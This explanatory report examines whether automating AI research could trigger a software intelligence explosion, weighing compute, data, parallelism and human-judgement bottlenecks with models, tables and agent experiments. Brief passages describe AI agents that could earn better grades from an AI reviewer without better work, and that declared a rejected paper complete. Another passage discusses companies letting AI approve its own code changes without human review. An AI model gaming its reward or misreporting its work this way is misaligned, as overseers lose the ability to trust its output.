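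Davidson's argument for smaller experiments depends on researchers being able to predict how a large model will behave from tests on small ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If researchers could make such predictions reliably, they could skip many large-scale tests. However, the GPT-4 result is mainly evidence about forecasting the performance of a known design, which is easier than predicting whether a new idea will still work at a thousand times the scale.

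Better researchers could also get more from each test. They could catch bugs before a run starts, choose more promising ideas, and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. The sample is tiny and the answers are guesses, but they suggest that people in the field think progress depends on more than the number of tests.

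Finally, some research needs little compute. A company can improve prompts, the tools around a model, or the short stages of training that follow the main run. Davidson argues that a shortage of compute can prevent an explosion only if it blocks all such routes, since AI researchers can concentrate on any that remain open. But the remaining routes may not yield enough progress for an explosion. He and Houlden suspect that gains from prompts and tools may shrink quickly when the underlying model stays the same.

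These replies make a low cap on software progress less plausible, but none of them rules out a cap. Davidson's estimate of a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year already allows for compute bottlenecks. At the tenfold annual growth assumed in the simulations, that rise would be five years of progress in one year. The simulations imply a probability of somewhere between 20% and 60% for that much progress. Davidson's range should be lower, as it is, because the simulations leave out the possibility of a hard cap.

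### When agents run out of easy improvements

The growth equation describes the state of AI software with a single number, so two companies at the same level of efficiency have the same prospects. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare improvements to apples on a tree: a person can reach all of them, while a robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

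$$h\,e^{-k_Hx_H-k_Ax_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-k_Hx_H}$$

Here *x* is spending and *k* is the rate at which that spending finds improvements, with the subscript *H* for humans and *A* for AI agents. Spending on agents appears only in the first term. Suppose there are 100 possible improvements. Agents can find 60 of them, and running more copies of the same agent does not raise that number. A dollar spent on agents finds those 60 ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. The company does best to run agents until they have found about 56, then switch to people.

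In this model, a new generation of agents brings a quick jump, after which people resume work at their old rate until better agents can make harder improvements. The jumps can turn into self-sustaining acceleration only if each generation improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. In Cunningham and Shetty's terms, a doubling of the agents' time horizon has to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond what the agents can currently do.

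Some of the evidence for this case comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 77 successive records, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21%, and large AI developers later adopted it. Two contributions made with AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by replacing slow code and merging operations. AI agents have done better elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let one try about 700 changes to his own small training program over two days. It found around 20 that he had missed, which together made training about 11% faster, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

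METR (2026) has since compared what people and agents achieve in the speedrun for the same money. It estimates that a further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents made their first gains more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test also covers only agents working alone, while in most AI research people decide when and how to use them.

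These results count against extrapolating from today's agents, because a return measured on human researchers may be too high for agents that soon exhaust what they can find. They count less against Eth and Davidson, whose argument begins once AI can do everything human researchers do, including finding the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out that human discoveries can open up new improvements for agents to find, and that agents can speed up human work. Agents are also improving quickly. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, up from its predecessor's 1.5%, and The Decoder suggests that this ability could help in the speedrun too.

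A stronger agent can still produce diminishing overall gains if it improves only part of the system. This is one way Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts end. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Repeatedly halving the compute used by that stage lowers the total from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, but never below 50. Overall efficiency never quite doubles, even though progress on the second stage may be accelerating. A spurt can also end when the stage that AI is improving nears its own limit.

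The spurt continues if AI also learns to improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. Cunningham and Shetty say pretraining is especially hard for AI to improve because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. The part of AI research that agents are slowest to improve may therefore also need the most chips.

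## The case that data runs short first

A company could have plenty of chips and plenty of automated researchers and still lack suitable material to train its models on. The standard formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) shows how this could happen:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}$$

Here *L* is a model's error in predicting text, *N* is the number of adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the amount of text it trains on. No model can remove the error *L*₀, and the other letters are positive constants. With more chips, a company can train a larger model and shrink the second term, but if it has run out of text, the third term does not change. If both terms are 0.2, even an infinitely large model would reduce the error by only 0.2. The company can reuse its text, but dozens of passes over a small collection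 work less well than fewer passes over a larger one.

### Four kinds of data

The formula describes pretraining, which uses text mostly from web pages. Companies used to get more text by copying more of the web, but the web is finite.

They also pay experts to write questions, answers and worked reasoning for models to imitate. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Two of the main suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025.

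Reinforcement learning needs simulated environments, programs in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. Some closely copy websites such as Amazon or Airbnb. At Mechanize, a company that builds environments, one engineer typically spends a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness in a leading model, according to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026). Specialists can be scarce too. Trajectory Labs, Peter McIntyre's company, also builds environments and needs people skilled at attacking AI systems to design some of its tasks. McIntyre told the news outlet Transformer that there are only so many of these people to hire, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop" (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, 2026).

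Feedback from real use is the hardest data to get in advance, because a company learns whether a model's legal advice won the case, or whether a model's business plan made money, only after someone has followed the advice or carried out the plan.

### Better algorithms or better data

Forecasters usually calculate algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI has improved, subtracting what extra training compute can explain, and crediting algorithms with the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. His main example compares two model families, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. They have nearly the same design and training method, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts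 of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks used to test models.

If Millidge is right, estimates of the return to research may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 1, for example, assumes that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. If half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from data that outsiders supplied, the return without new data would be only about 0.5, well below the threshold for a software intelligence explosion.

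Millidge relied on his experience in the field and conceded that his case was "theoretically just vibes". He also thought that true algorithmic advances had begun to matter more, especially in reinforcement learning. He proposed settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

The tripling that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a study by Ho and colleagues, which also offers an argument against a data shortage. The study covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates separately how fast better algorithms raised the value of a given model size and of a given amount of text. On the central estimates, the value of a given amount of text doubled about every nine months, while the value of a given model size took more than ten years to double. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think data won't become a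 bottleneck, because if better algorithms learn more from the same text, effective data can grow without new text.

The evidence for this reading is weak. The statistical model doesn't separate gains from better text from gains from better use of the same text, so Millidge's explanation fits the result equally well. Neither of the two rates differs significantly from zero, and only their combined effect is well established. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the study's first author, reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted the source of most of the estimated gains from text to model size. He now thinks that much of the progress plausibly comes from better data and from algorithms that work best at large scale, though he isn't sure this explanation is consistent with the numbers.

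*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports a later experiment close to the one Millidge proposed. Researchers took a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. Switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the oldest design to the newest.

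These models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, and the ten benchmarks were fairly easy. Small models probably benefit more from clean text because they have little capacity to spare for bad text. The researchers also suspect that newer designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small tests can't measure. With the newest design and data together, efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year, about half the threefold rise Ho and colleagues estimated. So the experiment supports Millidge's view for small models, but leaves much of the progress at the frontier unexplained.

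Automated researchers might also be able to take over some data work. Most newer training datasets are better selections from the same crawl of the web, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that an AI could test many such selections by training a model on each and comparing the results. That would improve training data faster, until the selections could get no better.

### One task a computer can check and one it can't

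A company that has used up its human-made examples can use a model to generate new ones, called synthetic data. The problem is separating the good examples from the bad.

Suppose the company wants its model to rewrite a sorting program so that it runs twice as fast. The model writes 1,000 versions. A computer runs each one, compares its output with the original's and measures its speed. If 20 versions pass, the company trains the model on those 20. In the next round perhaps 100 out of 1,000 pass, and the company can set a harder target. A similar method works in mathematics when checking an answer is easier than finding it. But if all 1,000 attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from. Millidge thinks this is why reinforcement learning took off only after language models were good enough to succeed sometimes.

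Automatic checks of code are imperfect, however. A sorting program can be fast and correct yet too tangled to maintain. Reed cites evidence from SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

Now suppose the company wants its model to persuade investors to fund a business. The model can write 1,000 pitches just as quickly, but no computer can check which would have raised money. A second model could grade them, but if its training data on fundraising is mostly articles, it will give higher grades to pitches that follow the articles' advice. Training the first model on the pitches graded highest will raise its grades, whether or not investors are any more willing to invest.

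Reed argues that most valuable work is more like pitching investors than writing a program. The web has plenty of advice about such work but few records of people doing it, whereas a programmer's code is itself the work. He compares training on that advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The company could record real meetings with investors, but it might wait months for each outcome. Reed argues that it couldn't reliably simulate the meetings either, because investors reveal what they want only through their choices.

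A model with better sample efficiency, the ability to learn more from fewer examples, would need fewer real pitches. Davidson told Transformer that he expects AI researchers to find such methods quickly. Human learning shows that greater efficiency is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than a self-driving car needs. Reed replies that sample efficiency can't help where no relevant data exist. That seems too strong, since some founders raise money on their first attempt with only general experience to guide them. But founders still learn a lot from the investors who turn them down, and an AI system as efficient as a person would presumably need some of the same feedback.

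### Narrow and broad capabilities

A company could become very good at tasks like the sorting program while improving slowly at tasks like the pitch. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting capability in two. Narrow capability, *C*₁, helps to improve algorithms. Broad capability, *C*₂, raises economic output. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *ε* for an elasticity, as before, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if

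$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

Broad capability doesn't appear in this condition, so the research loop can speed up without it. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the sum must still exceed 1 after the addition of another term:

$$\frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A}$$

This term measures how the benefit to broad capability from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. If a lack of data increasingly holds back work in the wider economy, the benefit shrinks and the term is negative. Suppose the original sum is 1.3 and this term is −0.5. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 23%, but the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 13%.

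Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and helping to find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. The intelligence explosion would then affect the wider economy much less than the pace of AI research suggested.

People disagree about whether even the research loop could run on checkable tasks alone. AI research also requires coordinating many projects, running huge computing clusters and exercising research judgement. Much of the knowledge needed for this is in people's heads, and Reed told Transformer that recording it would be slow. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect gathering enough data to take months and the first attempt to use the data to fail. He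 thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that an AI company's models do their research inside the company, so its staff can see exactly where the models fail and write demonstrations or tests for those points. This is a good answer to the concern about data for software research, but it doesn't help much with making chips, which happens at another company.

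Narrow progress could also become broad. Forethought expects that if automated researchers discovered a learning method as efficient as a person's, AI could learn most jobs from a few months of ordinary, messy data. It argues that learning methods carry over to new fields far better than trained models do. For example, AlphaZero used one method to master both chess and Go. But both games have exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero is weak evidence that one method would also work for a task like raising money. Forethought's better example is the transformer, a model design that engineers developed for text and that also works for sound and images. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could recognise the best general learning method without a wide range of real problems to try it on.

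### Buying data with compute

For tasks that a computer can check, a company can generate data by using more chip time. When 20 out of 1,000 attempts at the sorting program pass, each good example takes 50 attempts. If only one in 1,000 passes at a harder target, each takes 1,000. The shortage of examples is then a shortage of compute, and the company must take chips from experiments to relieve it. According to Transformer, some guesses are that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

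This spending can make algorithms look better than they are. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

Once AI surpasses human experts, companies can no longer buy better examples from people. Forethought expects AI systems to produce them by thinking for longer, which would take considerable compute, so that the next models can learn to do as well with less thought. It argues that this would slow every step of a software intelligence explosion by a similar factor without stopping the acceleration. If three doublings of efficiency would otherwise take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, a 50% delay would stretch them to 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, each still shorter than the last. But if the delay grew, so that the doublings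 took 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.4 times as long, they would take 3, 3.4 and 3.8 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on whether superhuman data take more compute to produce with each generation. It suggests that the delay may be small, because many fields already use data close to the best that people can provide, and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

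Better data could also loosen the compute limit. In early 2026 Ho observed that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was a more likely explanation than algorithms that depend on scale. He says better reinforcement learning environments alone might drive a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know how far they could take it. An AI system that could build an environment in an hour of chip time, instead of a week of an engineer's time, would remove one of the main human limits on data.

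Chips can't replace the investors, though. With twice as many chips, the company could write twice as many pitches and perhaps show them to more people, but it would still have to wait for those people to decide.

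## The case that human judgement and slow steps set the pace

Some steps in AI research depend on people. Somebody has to choose which question to study, judge whether a result is real, decide when to abandon an idea, and approve the changes that go into the next model. Where AI can't do these things well, people have to, and buying more chips doesn't make them think faster.

### The weak-link argument

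Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and ten spent choosing the question and judging the evidence. If AI makes the 90 days of work instant but leaves the other ten unchanged, the project takes ten days, a tenfold speedup. Further improvements to the automated work can't make the project any faster.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

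$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With *p* at 0.9, making the automated work ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast makes the project 9.2 times as fast, and further speedups add almost nothing. Running projects side by side doesn't help either. A researcher can judge one project while agents work on another, but if each needs ten days of her judgement, she can still finish only ten projects in 100 days.

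The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the work AI can do would bring only a small gain overall. That is true if half the work stays slow, because the whole process then runs slightly less than twice as fast. But if only a tenth stays slow, nine years of research would fit into one. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a process that is 95% automated, which could run at most twenty times as fast.

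So the weak-link argument allows a large jump in the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that the pace would jump eightfold after full automation, which is within a tenfold ceiling. Most of the acceleration they think could follow would require the slow steps to get faster too.

Amdahl's law applies to any slow step, including waiting for a training run to finish. So people who argue that human judgement is the limit need evidence that research is held up by judgement even when chips are available.

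### Two research questions and six days

The best evidence of this kind comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent and asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

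One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had internet access, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for chips, and six days to work, including a one-day extension.

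The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents had handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing servers, and people had to fix only one fault, in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent had built and released an iPhone app by itself.

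The agents also started with reasonable ideas, close to the ones the authors had first tried, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". An AI reviewer accepted none of the drafts in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

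Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. More credit would not have helped, so judgement rather than compute was the binding constraint in these two runs. Kirgis and colleagues think extra time would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

An agent with better judgement would presumably have spent the rest of the credit and might then have run short. The original training runs used far more chip time than the agents' runs did. The unspent credit is therefore weak evidence of what would limit a good automated researcher.

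To check that the agent software hadn't caused the earlier results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question in a third run, using GPT‑5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out different ideas and had little left to test the one it chose. A bigger budget might have helped, but better planning would have too, and the agent made many of the same mistakes as the other two.

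Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them have a reputation for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions like these rather than steady improvement on a fixed measure.

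### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks steady improvement on a fixed measure won't be enough. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development. But he expects friction to reduce the gains from each round of self-improvement, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

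One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's test error, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. A lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in doing so without damaging the model's other abilities.

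Lambert also doubts that a company with 10,000 agents could put them all to work on one problem. Copies of the same model tend to come up with the same solutions, and somebody has to give them tasks. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but he thinks few could come up with 300 tasks a day.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a similar idea to the equations for a software intelligence explosion. In those equations, every extra researcher normally adds something, even if less than the last. The paper adds a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel, so an explosion also depends on how fast better technology raises that ceiling. For example, if at most 1,000 agents can usefully work at once and a better algorithm lets the same chips run 2,000, the extra 1,000 add nothing.

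A limit on parallel work restricts how many agents are useful but not how fast each one thinks, so faster thinking could solve part of this problem. Agents could also assign tasks to one another, although Lambert expects them to run out of useful tasks too.

His last source of friction is that people will still decide who gets the chips. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but that better models can't remove it, because a company is unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars of compute without human involvement.

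Lambert's case rests on his experience of training models, and he offers no measurements of how much each friction slows progress. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which fits poorly with a linear trend. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, as Lambert predicted.

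### Review, deployment and the physical world

Human review slows research because people can read only so much code. Anthropic has run into this limit and now has Claude check every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic ran the tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. AI can evidently take over some of the checking, but it would have missed most of those bugs. Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

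Some human review is optional. A company can let AI approve its own changes as soon as it is willing to accept the risk, and a competitor that keeps its human reviewers may fall behind. Human review could therefore stop limiting the pace before AI is good at reviewing, or keep limiting it afterwards because companies or regulators insist on human reviewers.

Other steps can't go faster, whatever anyone chooses. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Delays like this limit how fast AI can change medicine, factories, courts and other parts of the economy. They affect software research inside an AI company much less, because that research doesn't have to wait for drug trials.

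Slow deployment can still hold back research by limiting the revenue available to buy compute. Technologik quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he can't buy $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027 on the assumption that the company will keep growing tenfold. If growth came a year late, or were only fivefold, he says, the company would go bankrupt. When legal disputes, regulation or old computer systems delay customers' adoption of AI, the company earns less and can't safely order as many chips.

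A company can sometimes redesign a process to avoid its slowest step. Technologik gives the example of Indian drug makers in the 1990s, which got around the West's lead in research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs, though this still took years of trial and dealings with regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan add that some bottlenecks stay hidden until earlier ones are gone. They say, for instance, that the importance of energy infrastructure for data centres became clear only after companies had begun to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the centres. Hidden bottlenecks are a good reason to expect delays that nobody has listed, though companies also spend heavily to remove a bottleneck once they find it.

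### Anthropic's test of research decisions

Anthropic has some evidence that AI is getting better at judgement. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's actual step was better.

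Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could shift each figure by about eight percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test behind the 64% included only moments when Anthropic's staff had made a poor choice, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both percentages applied to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions half the time only if about two thirds of the researchers' choices were poor.

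A model could still catch mistakes by giving a second opinion. But Anthropic knew where the mistakes were because it could see how each session ended. A researcher in the middle of a project would need judgement to decide when to trust the model.

The test also covers small decisions within a session, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could handle many of those. They reran experiments and added checks when a reviewer objected, but they failed at larger decisions, such as whether to abandon an approach. A model could therefore keep improving on Anthropic's test and still write papers that experts reject.

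A Claude model judging another Claude model may favour suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic ran the second set of 127 moments to check for this, and the low score rules out a judge that always prefers the AI's suggestion. A milder bias is still possible and could account for part of the 64%. Outside researchers could test for it by choosing the moments themselves and asking human experts to compare the two suggestions without knowing which came from AI. Better still, they could carry out both suggestions and see which one solved the problem.

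Outsiders can't do this without access to Anthropic's private sessions, and they have reason to want that access. METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report from February didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal research tests and a staff survey. A company may want its models to look capable to investors and harmless to regulators, so it could err by either overstating or understating what they can do.

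Even an outside review may leave readers with little to check. When METR examined Anthropic's research later in 2026, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the details could show other developers how to speed up.

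### Will better models remove the limit?

Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, Anthropic says, people could spend most of their time on the small share of work that sets direction and leave the rest to Claude. It thinks this alone would bring "compounding acceleration". By Amdahl's law, though, if people must always do 5% of the work, research can speed up at most twentyfold before the pace levels off. The gains can keep compounding only if the human share keeps shrinking, which requires AI to take over judgement too.

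The main reason to doubt that AI will acquire good research judgement is the way companies now train models. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes many of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics, to reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. He argues that such progress needn't bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires. A computer can't easily check, for example, whether a research question was worth asking.

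Kirgis and colleagues point to a possible way around this. The AI reviewer in their experiment consistently rejected both papers it was given, and both deserved rejection. If AI can recognise poor research more reliably than it can produce good research, a company could use the reviewer's verdicts as the reward in training. But because neither paper was good, the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad or rejects everything. The reviewer also tended to describe the papers as close to acceptable, while the human experts thought they were far from it. An agent trained on such verdicts might earn better grades without producing better work, as the model that wrote pitches did.

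Forecasts differ widely. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AI systems as good as the best human researchers were "a couple of months away". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reads METR's findings as showing no clear bottlenecks ahead. METR reported no evidence of major bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but Infobae notes that METR had no confidence in this conclusion. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

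Repeating the experiment on unpublished papers would help settle the question, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with newer models and more papers. If experts begin to accept the agents' papers while budgets stay the same, the limit was temporary. If several generations of models get better at engineering but keep abandoning good ideas too early, the limit looks more lasting, at least under current training methods. On Anthropic's test, a rise in the 20% score would mean more than a rise in the 64% score, because it would show models improving on researchers' good decisions.

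METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget above which people are more cost-effective than agents. If one generation of agents gave better value than people up to $5,000 and the next did so up to $50,000, that would suggest the newer agents take longer to run out of useful ideas. So far METR has illustrated the measure only with the NanoGPT speedrun, which is scored on time, so it doesn't yet test how well agents choose research questions.

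If agents learn to write papers that experts accept, researchers could double the agents' chip time and see whether their work improves. An improvement would mean compute had become a limit on their research, and that they had better uses for chips than the Opus agents, which left most of their credit unspent.

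## Can more research labour replace more experiments?

The compute view and the software view both assume that automated researchers will be plentiful, but they disagree about how much those researchers could do with a fixed supply of chip time for experiments. If extra labour is a poor replacement for experiments, a company with a million AI researchers will soon progress only as fast as its chips allow. But if labour can easily replace experiments, the researchers can keep speeding up progress by choosing and designing their experiments well and making them smaller. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ.

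### How a ceiling arises

Let *Y* be the pace of software progress, *K* the compute available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, human or AI. A standard formula relates them while keeping σ constant:

$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit. If ρ is below 0, which means σ is below 1, then *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. The pace can never exceed

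$$Y_{\max}=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}=\alpha^{1/\rho}K$$

If ρ is above 0, the labour term grows without limit as labour increases, and so does the pace. If ρ is 0 and σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^α *L*^(1−α). The pace still has no ceiling, but raising it by a given percentage takes a larger percentage increase in labour.

With α at 0.5, and compute and labour both starting at 1, the pace also starts at 1. It then rises with labour as follows:

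| σ | ρ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Small differences in σ hardly matter until research labour is abundant, but then they matter a great deal. This makes σ hard to measure early enough for the estimate to be useful.

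The ceiling also depends on α. At the starting point, α equals compute's share of research spending, provided the company minimises its costs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, guess that leading AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If α is two thirds instead of a half, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71.

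Fixed compute can also prevent acceleration even when it sets no ceiling on research effort. If σ = 1 and compute has two thirds of the weight, 1% more labour adds only a third of 1% to research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that this cuts the return to research to a third of its usual value, which puts all their central estimates below 1, the threshold for acceleration.

These results all assume that *K* is fixed, but as Davidson argues, better algorithms can reduce the compute each test needs. If an efficiency gain doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of tests they can run, the ceiling in the formula also doubles, and the return to research keeps its full value. So the dispute is partly about σ and partly about which tests count.

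### Borrowed estimates

For years nobody had an estimate of σ for AI research, so people used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI used 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had found for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concluded that software progress alone would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Davidson's Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. With α at 0.5, these estimates imply a maximum pace of software progress between 2 and 100 times today's.

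Davidson gives several reasons not to trust the borrowed numbers. The studies behind them often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. In the table, doubling labour gives almost the same result in every row, so a formula that fits such data well could still be badly wrong about a thousandfold increase. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not the effect of smarter or faster ones. Finally, AI researchers can run a smaller experiment first, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

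Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this may be because a business with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but later invents methods that suit the workers and machines it has. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, since they may need experiments to find out which ways of doing research with fewer experiments work.

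Davidson guesses that any cap is probably above 30 times today's pace, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. He based this on thinking through what abundant labour could do and on talking to AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap. He also says the two ends of his range hardly differ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, the speedups at the two ends differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,000-fold, although even the lower one is tenfold.

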